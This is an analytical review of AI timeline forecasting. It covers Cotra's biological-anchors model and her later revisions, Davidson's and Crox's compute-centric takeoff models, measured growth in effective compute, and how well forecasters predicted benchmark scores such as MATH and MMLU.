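1. Training compute in July 2025 was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. Efficiency gains of two to three times a year over five years multiply to between 2⁵ = 32 and 3⁵ = 243.
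3. Effective compute is therefore 1.6 × 10²⁸ to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms.

As a check, five years of growth at Astral Codex Ten's rate of 10.7 times a year would take GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute, which is within the range. The models of 2026 may be no further ahead. If the largest used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Nesov guessed, six years of efficiency gains would put its effective compute between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

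| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Grok 4's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | Passed, by a factor of 1.6 to 12 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | Short by a factor of 80 to 600 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | Short by 25,000 to 190,000 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | Short by 250,000 to 1.9 million |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | Short by 0.8 to 6 billion |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | Short by 0.8 to 6 trillion |

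Only the lifetime anchor has been passed, and that depends on how quickly algorithms are estimated to have improved. Grok 4 passes it if their efficiency rose at least 1.8-fold a year. If the compute needed halved every three and a half years, as Cotra assumed for that anchor, Grok 4 falls short, at the equivalent of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate would allow the shift to reasoning models to count as a further tenfold gain. That would raise the top of Grok 4's range to about 10³⁰ FLOP, still below the short-horizon median.

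Passing the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP without producing transformative AI doesn't refute the anchor, because half of its distribution lies above that point. The anchor also had little weight in Cotra's model. Grok 4's effective compute is about what her trends projected for 2029 to 2032, when she put the chance that a transformative model would be affordable at around 10%. The lack of a transformative model so far therefore rules out about a tenth of her overall distribution. Cotra had made the same kind of adjustment in 2020.

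If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would reach the short-horizon median in 2027 or 2028 and the medium-horizon median around 2031. The largest known training run did not grow in 2026, so these dates may be too early. Reaching these medians would test the anchors much more severely than anything has yet, because the short- and medium-horizon anchors together have half of the total weight.

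### The argument in 2026

In February 2026, Alexander partly defended the method in Astral Codex Ten. He argued that compute had driven progress as Cotra expected, that no new paradigm had disrupted the trends, and that the main fault was the rate assumed for algorithmic progress. He also argued that the odd anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest cancel out and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives nearly the same answer as the full model. In the worked example, that anchor alone gives 2049 and the full model gives 2052.

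Alexander also thought that the short-horizon anchor had already been ruled out, because AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being transformative. But the length of the tasks a model can complete, which METR measures, is different from the effective horizon length in Cotra's model. Models trained mostly to predict the next word can now complete tasks that take people hours, which if anything makes short-horizon training look more promising. No known model has yet used as much training compute as the short-horizon anchor's median estimate.

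His verdict on the method as a whole is also premature. He favours the model partly because, with corrected growth rates, it produces a date close to what many people now expect. Agreement with current opinion is much weaker evidence than agreement with an actual event, and the corrected model still relies on the same untested compute requirement.

One critic on LessWrong replied that a method deserves no credit when its errors happen to cancel. Rough estimates work when each input is nearly right, because five independent errors of a factor of two typically combine into an error of less than a factor of five. They fail when an input is unrelated to the quantity being estimated, as the critic thought the computation done by prehistoric worms was. The critic also saw reasoning models as the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted, since GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 with at most about ten times the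 training compute, whereas earlier generations had taken about a hundred times. Others replied that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so its gains are limited and training compute remains as important as before.

Another commenter suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander found this less likely after looking into it, because she had only one systematic study of algorithmic progress in machine learning to use. The commenter pointed out that when Cotra revised her views in 2022, she found several other ways to shorten the forecast. Those revisions show how much freedom the model allows, but they aren't evidence that she misused it.

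David Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific problem, which Alexander relayed in *Open Thread 422* (2026), asking whether everyone had missed it. Cotra's penalty for machines being less efficient than brains drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph puts the penalty at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, though the model's central figure is one order of magnitude. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, yet the model uses the result as an estimate for 2020 algorithms. If the computing power that algorithms need halves every two to three years, it falls 100- to 1,000-fold in twenty years, so the choice of starting year alone could shift the requirement by two or three orders of magnitude. Cotra's comparison of 2020 models with bees and mice does tie the estimate to 2020, but its precision depends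 on how well anyone can judge whether a program that plays StarCraft is as intelligent as a bee.

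## Why the biological-anchors medians moved earlier

Cotra shortened her own forecast while the argument over the anchors was still going on. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), she moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. The figures are her personal probabilities, not output from the model, and they moved further at the later end:

| Probability of transformative AI | Year reached, 2020 forecast | Year reached, 2022 forecast |
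|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | 2064 | 2050 |

Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which triples the odds from 0.18 to 0.54. She was therefore treating what she had learned since 2020 as three times more likely if transformative AI comes by 2036 than if it doesn't.

Commenters noticed that Cotra's probabilities were spread oddly over time. She gave a 10% chance by 2026, only 5% for the next four years and then 20% for the six after that. After 2040, the chance dropped from almost 4% a year to 1%. Cotra defended the later drop, arguing that spending on training can't keep rising at its present pace for decades, but agreed that the numbers would shift if she thought about them longer.

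### Her reasons, and one that was missing

Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was that she now expected a less broadly capable model to be enough. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of the work in AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon lead to ones that could automate the rest of science. For example, if human researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI assistants that made them ten times as fast would cut that to one year. Her definition of transformative AI stayed the same, but the first system that could bring it about would be narrower and presumably take less compute to train.

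Some readers doubted this step. One argued that AI research is limited more by compute than by labour, so a company with unlimited free researchers and no extra chips might not go much faster. This reader cited the benchmark records that had surprised forecasters, which came from fairly simple methods and enormous amounts of compute. Another thought that automated researchers would soon run out of easy adjustments to existing networks, and saw no reason why those adjustments would add up to a system that could do science in general.

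The lower bar also weakened the case for long training horizons. In 2020 that case had depended mainly on the assumption that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability called meta-learning. Cotra had seen little sign that training for meta-learning was getting cheaper, but she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need it. Programming suits short-horizon training unusually well. Companies have vast amounts of code and can record engineers as they work. Most of the thinking behind a program also shows up in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the work that produced it.

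She therefore gave separate weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough, with only a little further training. A language model's horizon is about one second, compared with a median of 32 seconds for the short-horizon anchor, which cuts the requirement from 10³¹ FLOP to about 3 × 10²⁹. By the arithmetic in the earlier example, a project could afford that in 2033 instead of 2037. The requirement is only 3 to 20 times Grok 4's training compute, converted to 2020 terms, so this hypothesis will be tested well before the medium-horizon anchor.

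Her next reason was that the 2020 model extended past trends in spending, chips and algorithms without accounting for how AI progress could itself speed them up. At Carl Shulman's prompting, she now expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in research, and AI systems to do some of that research themselves.

The remaining reasons were smaller. The original model had assumed an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would work with some large but not astronomical amount of compute. Deep learning had not stalled in the following two years, which made her modestly more confident that scaling would work. Progress on some benchmarks had also been faster than forecasters expected, though she was unsure how much weight to give this.

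The last change corrected the price of computation, so that each 2020 dollar bought nearly ten times as much. In the medium-horizon example, this correction alone moves the date from 2049 to 2045, a surprisingly large effect. It has also held up worst of the changes, because the estimated costs of actual training runs imply a price closer to the original one.

Cotra did not list a faster trend in algorithmic progress among the reasons for her first ten-year revision, though she did expect investment to speed up that progress later. Her assumption about this trend proved to be the most inaccurate of her inputs. One commenter asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years, when a researcher at Epoch AI was suggesting one year. In the medium-horizon example, the faster rate alone brings the date forward by ten years, as much as her whole revision.

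She also gave reasons for later dates, which she thought were weaker overall. The Chinchilla result meant that a model of a given size needed more data. She was also surprised that language models had found so little commercial use beyond novelty. She had expected assistants that could write emails and do simple shopping, and programming tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. One reader attributed the delay to large companies' fear of a public-relations disaster. ChatGPT appeared about four months later, and the lack of commercial use soon became a much weaker reason for a later date.

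### What Davidson's feedback loops add

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy built the feedback into a full model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He kept Cotra's comparison between the compute a system needs and the compute a developer can afford, but made progress depend on research effort. He also forecast a different target, artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that could "readily" do any cognitive task as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that using the AI would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. This is a weaker condition than Cotra's because it doesn't require that anyone has deployed the AI or that economic growth has changed.

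The model uses a standard tool from growth economics in which progress follows from the research put in. For software, each doubling of research input produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. If input grows 2.4-fold in a year, efficiency therefore grows by

2.4^1.25 ≈ 3 times

The input to AI research can grow because companies spend more or because AI systems take over some of the work. Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make it about 1.3 times as fast, and that automating 40% would make it about 1.8 times as fast. Better AI attracts more investment and does more of the research, which produces better AI.

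How early automation begins to speed up AI development depends on the gap in compute between useful AI and fully general AI. Davidson's median estimate was that AGI would require 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and he thought that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, would need 10,000 times less. Automation shortens the time between these two points by a factor of about 2.5.

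For a fixed AGI requirement, a wider gap makes AGI arrive sooner, because helpful AI systems appear earlier and have longer to speed up the research. When Davidson narrowed the gap enough to cut the time needed to cross it by two years, the projected AGI date moved three years later.

With its original inputs, Davidson's model gives full automation at around 2040. Astral Codex Ten puts its median at 2043, against 2053 for Cotra's model, and attributes the ten-year difference to AI improving itself. This feedback may account for more than ten years, because Davidson's compute requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP is about thirty times the medium-horizon median and is out of reach until 2055 in the worked example. But Davidson also changed other inputs, and the two models have different targets, so the size of the effect can't be determined from the dates alone.

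By late 2026 there was some evidence that AI had begun to speed up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone. On Davidson's figures, that corresponds to automating a little under 40% of the cognitive work in AI research. The estimate covers one company and has a wide range, but it supports Cotra's main reason for moving her date earlier, since the systems responsible learned largely from short-horizon training. It does not yet show that faster AI research leads to much faster economic growth.

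### The 2025 rerun

In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with newer inputs and got a date of about 2030. Crox made two changes. Astral Codex Ten attributes the result to the first, replacing the old growth rates with Epoch AI's measured ones, but the second matters at least as much.

The first change was to raise the growth of effective compute from about 2.5 times a year to about 12 times. For the second, Crox assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He put their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms, and used Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% automation requires six orders of magnitude more effective compute. On these assumptions, full automation needs about 2 × 10³² FLOP, one five-thousandth of Davidson's figure.

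| Inputs to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Assumed current automation only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Changing the growth rates alone moves the date five or six years earlier, and changing the automation assumption alone moves it eight years earlier. Changing both moves it eleven or twelve years, less than the sum, because the automation assumption lowers the compute requirement and so leaves fewer years in which faster growth can make a difference. The 2030 date is the average of three scenarios, with dates of 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. Two of the scenarios allow growth to slow.

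Crox called the second change the more debatable one. He based the 2.5% on METR's tests of research engineering and on interviews with AI researchers, and accepted that the true share could be as low as 0.25% or as high as 15%. The assumed distance from slight to full automation is a greater weakness than the exact share. Using 1% instead of 2.5% raises the requirement to 5 × 10³² FLOP, a difference that growth of 12 times a year covers in about four months. In his conservative scenario, the distance is eight orders of magnitude and the requirement is about 10³⁵ FLOP.

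This version makes almost no use of biology. Cotra estimated the compute requirement from the brain, whereas Crox extrapolated from what existing systems could do. The 2030 date is therefore poor evidence that Cotra's anchors were right, although people sometimes cite it as such.

In the aggressive scenario, AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, which has not happened. In the central scenario, AI could do about 30% of cognitive work in 2026, but overall progress would barely speed up before 2028. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the speed-up came sooner.

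### How fast effective compute was supposed to grow

Astral Codex Ten attributes the error in the 2050 date mainly to algorithmic progress, which Cotra and Davidson expected to be about 30% a year and Epoch AI measured at about 200%. By its figures, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Crox gives 2.5 and 12 for what appear to be the same quantities. Multiplying the inputs together explains most of the difference between the two sets of figures. This calculation assumes that Cotra's algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every three years, the middle of the rates she used.

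| Yearly growth factor | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | 2.9 | 1.26 | 3.6 |
| Cotra, after 2025 | 1.9 | 1.26 | 2.4 |
| Davidson's original inputs | About 2 | About 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Measured, per Astral Codex Ten | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 |
| Measured, per Crox | 4 to 5 | 3 | About 12 |

The 3.6 figure fits Cotra's path up to 2025, over which she expected the cost of the largest run to rise from $20 million to $1 billion. Her model then assumes much slower growth in spending, and the combined figure falls to 2.4, close to Davidson's. For measured growth, Crox used a higher figure for physical compute. The retrospective also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of physical compute, but that figure is unrelated to Cotra's expectations.

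Comparing growth rates makes Cotra's error on physical compute look larger than it was. She thought somebody could already afford 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2020, about seven times what GPT-3 used. At her growth rate of 2.9 times a year, that becomes 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, very close to what Grok 4 used. Actual compute started lower but grew faster. Her rate of algorithmic progress gives a gain of about 3 times over five years, while later measurements suggest 32 to 243 times. Her forecast of effective compute for 2025 was therefore too low by a factor of roughly 10 to 80, nearly all of it due to algorithms. Alexander's diagnosis is right, and comparing levels of compute supports it better than his comparison of growth rates does.

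### Twelve orders of magnitude

An error in the growth rate matters so much because the distance is so great. Alexander describes the problem as crossing twelve orders of magnitude, which would take GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP to 3 × 10³⁵, about ten times the medium-horizon median. At a constant growth factor g, the time needed is

years = 12 ÷ log₁₀ g

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date, starting from 2020 |
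|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (superforecasters' inputs) | 59 | 2079 |
| 2.4 (Cotra after 2025) | 32 | 2052 |
| 3.6 (Cotra before 2025) | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 (measured) | 12 | 2032 |

Constant growth of 3.6 times a year would have given a date in the early 2040s. Cotra's model gives a date in the 2050s because it assumes that growth slows after 2025 and again when spending reaches its limit. The retrospective's comparison of 3.6 with 10.7 therefore explains only part of why her date was so late.

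Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which separates their dates by about 27 years under Cotra's trends but by less than seven years with growth of 10.7 times a year. Alexander's remark that the choice of horizon hardly matters compared with algorithmic progress is true only if growth continues at something like the measured rate.

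Spending on the largest training run can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year indefinitely. From about $1 billion in 2025, it would reach Cotra's limit of 1% of American output around 2030. Effective compute would then grow a little over fourfold a year, assuming algorithms kept tripling in efficiency annually. That would delay the medium-horizon median by less than a year, because most of the required growth in effective compute would already have happened. A slowdown in algorithmic progress would delay it more. The largest known run had already stopped growing in 2026.

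The top row of the table uses the slow growth in spending and chip price-performance that the XPT superforecasters expected. When the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' figures from the tournament into Cotra's model, the median was near 2090. That is later than constant growth suggests, partly because the superforecasters also assumed lower starting spending. So within three years, careful people using the same basic method could have defended dates from about 2030 to 2090. The later date is now hard to defend because spending grew far faster than the superforecasters expected.

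Marius Hobbhahn criticized the use of fixed inputs, and allowing for faster growth would have raised Cotra's probability for 2031. If she had given her own trends an 80% chance and growth of 10.7 times a year a 20% chance, the combined probability would have been 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%, or 18%. The 10% is the share of her distribution of compute requirements that is affordable by 2031 under her own trends, and the 50% is the approximate share under the faster growth.

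Cotra tested how much her inputs mattered, but Astral Codex Ten points out that the model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median many people now hold. It suggests that a formal analysis with distributions would have identified algorithmic progress as the input to worry about. That would have required a distribution wide enough to include a tripling each year. Hobbhahn expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, but he had two more years of data.

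### Did social pressure move the dates?

Some critics suspect that the forecasts followed opinion among the people around Cotra. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten found it suspicious that her revision and a colleague's both went the way opinion was already moving. The commenter conceded that both revisions came before the release of ChatGPT, which is when opinion changed most.

Cotra herself acknowledged in 2022 that she faced pressure in both directions when revising her forecast. A large revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable, which gave her a motive to move too little. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and many had staked their careers on it. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late. She had hardly ever heard that they were too early, although almost everyone outside her circle would have thought so. This is a good reason to discount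 agreement within that circle, but it can't explain the gap between forecast and measured algorithmic progress, which anyone can check independently.

A related charge is that Open Philanthropy held back Davidson's work until ChatGPT had made short timelines respectable. A commenter who had watched the team at work rejected this in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. According to the commenter, the team's investigations usually took more than a year, including a slow round of expert review before publication. Davidson had also published two other reports in 2021, so a report he began that year and worked on throughout 2022 would naturally have appeared in 2023.

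### What the original forecast still claims

Defenders of the 2020 forecast reply that nothing has falsified it, since 2050 was only a median. One defender compared it to life expectancy. A 52-year-old American woman in 1990 could expect to live until about 2020, but nobody would have called that a prediction that she would die that year. About one in twenty such women died by 2005.

Even an early arrival of transformative AI would count against Cotra's forecast less than people tend to assume. She gave a 15% probability to arrival by 2036. If it arrives by then, a rival who said 40% will have given the outcome 2.7 times as much probability, which is a clear but not overwhelming advantage. This argument holds for her headline date, but not for her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, which could be checked against measurements and was wrong.

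Cotra has since moved her forecast to well before 2040. In an exchange with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that readers were citing by the end of 2025, she gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032. The 2020 model gave about 5% by 2028 and about 10% by 2031 or 2032. Part of the difference comes from a change of target, because the new dates were for a milestone considerably weaker than transformative AI. One participant guessed that the stricter target would add about two years.

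In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. She gave a 5% chance to AI that outperforms the best human expert in every field. Within two months, in the blog's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she judged her forecasts of programming ability far too cautious but kept the 10%, because automating research also requires judgement and creativity. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), she warned that for forecasters who expect powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the time until their median date.

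Cotra's latest published view, from November 2026, is about the speed of AI research and gives no new median for transformative AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses METR's report on Anthropic. She now works at METR but had no part in the report. Under Anthropic's safety policy, acceleration is "dramatic" when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. Anthropic had told prospective shareholders that it might soon reach this threshold. Cotra concluded that it probably already had, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

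## Forecasts of benchmark scores

One of Cotra's smaller reasons for moving her forecast earlier in 2022 was that some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, so anyone can check a forecast of next year's best score once the year is over. Some forecasters judge the likely score from whatever evidence seems relevant, while others fit a curve to past results and extend it. In 2021, neither group accounted for how much researchers would soon improve the performance of models of a given size.

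### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks as of the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy.

Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH contains problems from American competitions for strong secondary-school students, and a model has to work out the answer instead of picking it from a list. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, at levels from secondary school to professional exams. Planned Obsolescence reports that at the beginning of 2021 the best model scored about 7% on MATH, while computer-science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%. It also reports that on MMLU, guessing scores 25%, GPT-3 scored 44%, and 89.8% would match the 95th percentile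 of human test-takers in each subject. MATH's creators observed that scores rose very slowly with model size and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Subject knowledge | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
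| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Recognising images altered to mislead | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Two of the four results, those for MATH and MMLU, were above the forecasters' 90% range. The other two were inside the range but near its edges. Progress was slower than the forecasters expected only on the altered images.

Forecasters predicted that the best score on MATH would be 12.7% by 30 June 2022. Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on that day. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) puts the previous record at 7%, so the forecast would have looked too high if Google had waited until July. Even then, the forecasters would not have deserved much credit, since their central estimate didn't pass 50% until 2025.

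Some features of the contest probably made the forecasts worse. The prize money was about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, and one participant suspected that showing the current score beside each question pulled uninformed forecasters towards it. These problems do not explain the whole error. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast 2026 MATH scores. They could enter any distribution they liked, yet Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

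The ranges should have been wider in any case, because researchers had tried very few methods on MATH by 2021, and scores on a new benchmark can jump early. On LAMBADA, where models predict the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication.

AI researchers don't seem to have done any better. In 2021, Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected a score above 50% as early as 2025, and he thought most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did. Planned Obsolescence describes a mid-2022 survey in which machine-learning experts thought it would take years before AI could write an essay for a secondary-school history class, which ChatGPT could do within months.

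### The second year

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 after an hour's discussion with his research group. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the reasoning in enough detail for readers to check it as well as the result.

For MATH, he estimated that the best score had risen about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and extending that trend in a straight line gave 85.1% for June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so he assumed 60% of that rate, which gave 71%. He also listed possible improvements to Minerva, guessed how much each would add, and again got 71%. After seeing that the Metaculus median was 74%, he settled on 73%, with an 80% range of 55% to 90%. The actual score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution.

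For MMLU, he noticed that the record holder, Chinchilla, was much weaker than Minerva on science and mathematics. A model that matched the better of the two in each subject would score 74.2% without any new ideas. He allowed for further progress and chose a median of 82%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, which was at the 66th percentile of his forecast. The Hypermind forecasters' median was 72.5%, lower than the combined score of the two existing models, and the result again fell far outside their range. Their median of 64.1% for MATH was reasonable.

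Steinhardt acknowledged that two good results are not much evidence of calibration. He would also settle any ambiguity in the MATH question himself, an arrangement he called "a bit sketchy". His reasoning was fairly accurate, though. Most of the improvements he listed for MATH happened, and they seem to have contributed about as much as he thought they might. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data, and that a new model can be worse than an old one in some respect.

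Steinhardt judged that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Its longer-range forecasts were less accurate. In July 2022, its median forecast for the best MATH score was 83% in 2024 and 88% in June 2025. Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus users to forecast the best score before 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%. The crowd had therefore expected the best model to get 12% of the problems wrong in June 2025, but a model got only about 5% wrong six months earlier. The crowd's last forecast on Barnett's question was 95%, but users could revise it until the day the question closed.

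### Superforecasters and experts on the same tests

The XPT's participants answered questions about MATH and MMLU in 2022, when Minerva's result was new. They also forecast scores on QuALITY, a test of comprehension of long passages, and the year in which an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave these probabilities to what later happened:

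| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave every outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. The olympiad result surprised both groups most. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the company's model took the 2025 exam in two sessions of four and a half hours, as human contestants do. It had no tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Wei said the company had not used a narrow method built for the task. Someone in 2022 who expected a specialised theorem-proving program to win gold would have been wrong about the kind of system.

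The superforecasters did poorly on MATH partly because they did not know the current record. In the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for the 2024 score was 55%, although Minerva had just scored 50.3%. Steinhardt attributes the low forecast to their failure to foresee Minerva, but says that they may have run short of time and that the experts may already have heard about the result. By the final stage, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts considerably. One participant cited the results of the Hypermind contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

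The experts' final median for MATH in 2024 was 80%, with a 95th percentile of 95%. These figures suggest that they assigned a probability of about 5%, not 21.4%, to a score as high as the 94.8% on Metaculus. The institute may have combined individual answers in another way or used a different score, so the order of the two groups is more reliable than the exact percentages. Before the questions resolved, Steinhardt ranked the groups in the same order in *AI forecasting two years in*, using Metaculus forecasts for 2024 in place of the outcome.

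The experts had no such lead over the tournament as a whole, where the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. The climate questions suggest why:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
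| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

On the climate questions, the experts also expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. They were mostly different people from the AI experts, so this doesn't prove that the two groups shared a bias. But someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have been more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate, even without knowing much about either.

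Individual participants did no better than trend extrapolation across all resolved questions, but a straight line could not have predicted the MATH scores. In August 2021 there was hardly any trend to extend. A year later, Steinhardt's line of 2.9 points a month would have reached 100% around the end of 2023. He discounted that trend, which brought his forecast for June 2023 much closer to the actual score.

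### Predicting scores from scale

A more careful kind of extrapolation replaces the calendar with the size of the training run. Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) did this for dozens of benchmarks that OpenAI had used to test GPT-3. OpenAI had published scores for eight models of different sizes, and Finnveden's method had four steps:

1. He sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories and rescaled the scores, so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best achievable result.
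2. He plotted each category against the models' loss. All eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, which is an inefficiently large amount for the small ones. They were therefore unusually good for their size, and a plot against size would have understated the benefit of scaling up.
3. He fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the scores, using the logarithm of the loss.
4. He used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to find the number of parameters and tokens that would give each level of loss, and from these the training compute.

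The S-curve has the form

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

where x measures scale on a logarithmic axis, x₀ is the scale at which the score is halfway up and k is the steepness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a rescaled score of 50% and one with ten times the compute has 60%. A straight line reaches 90% after three more tenfold increases. The S-curve multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.5 each time, from 1.5 at 60% to the 9 that correspond to 90%, and that takes about four and a half. With only eight models, none of them near the top, the data could not show which shape was right. Finnveden expected the lines to be too optimistic above 90% and the S-curves more likely to be too low than too high.

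Most categories improved at similar rates, and GPT-3 scored about as well as the smaller models' results implied. The exceptions were arithmetic and unscrambling words, where small models made no progress and larger ones then improved steeply. Finnveden thought these were narrow tasks that depended on learning a trick, and that such steep rises were unlikely across a wide range of tasks.

He concluded that near-maximum scores would require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of about $1 billion at 2020 prices. If developers merely scaled up GPT-3, he thought it more likely than not that they would reach those scores with 100,000 to 1 million times its compute, for $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better algorithms and cheaper chips might reduce the cost to $1–10 billion within five to ten years. He thought such a model could easily be adapted to customer service, routine office work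 and help with research, but would probably not automate most of the economy. Its size would be close to Cotra's median for a transformative model, which he treated as some support for her figure. The support is limited because it depends on her assumption that a model good enough at very short tasks is also large enough for long ones.

In April 2022 Google described PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model trained on 780 billion tokens with about eight times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden checked his curves against it in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022). Google had not published PaLM's loss, so he inferred it from the model's size and data. The average score was right on the trend. Scores for common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension were also on the trend, but those for question answering, choosing the right ending for a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to were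 below it.

Finnveden was cautious about this success, partly because the average arbitrarily gave every group of tests the same weight. The curves were also based on the algorithms of 2020. After two years of improvements, PaLM should have been above them, so matching the trend was somewhat disappointing. The Chinchilla paper had also just shown that the old scaling laws overstated the compute needed for a given loss. In a later update, GPT-4 also matched the trend, although OpenAI had published results for only four of the benchmarks.

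Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* (2023) tested this kind of forecast more systematically, with 36 models of 11 designs, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI hid the results of the largest models, fitted S-curves to the rest and compared them with the hidden scores. Predictions of the average score over a large set of tasks, made one order of magnitude of compute ahead, were off by six percentage points on average. Single tasks were harder to predict. More than half of those predictions were within 10%, but a few were very far off. A curve fitted only to models with low scores also can't show where a steep rise will begin, and someone forecasting MATH in 2021 had only such models to work with.

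### From PaLM to Minerva

Minerva, the model that upset the MATH forecasts, was PaLM with additional training. Within three months, then, the same underlying model was on trend in Finnveden's check and far above the forecasts on Hypermind. Google trained it on another 26 billion tokens of mathematical and technical text, about 3% of what PaLM had already seen, so training compute also rose by only about 3%. No curve of MATH scores against training compute could have shown a jump from 7% to 50% for so small an increase.

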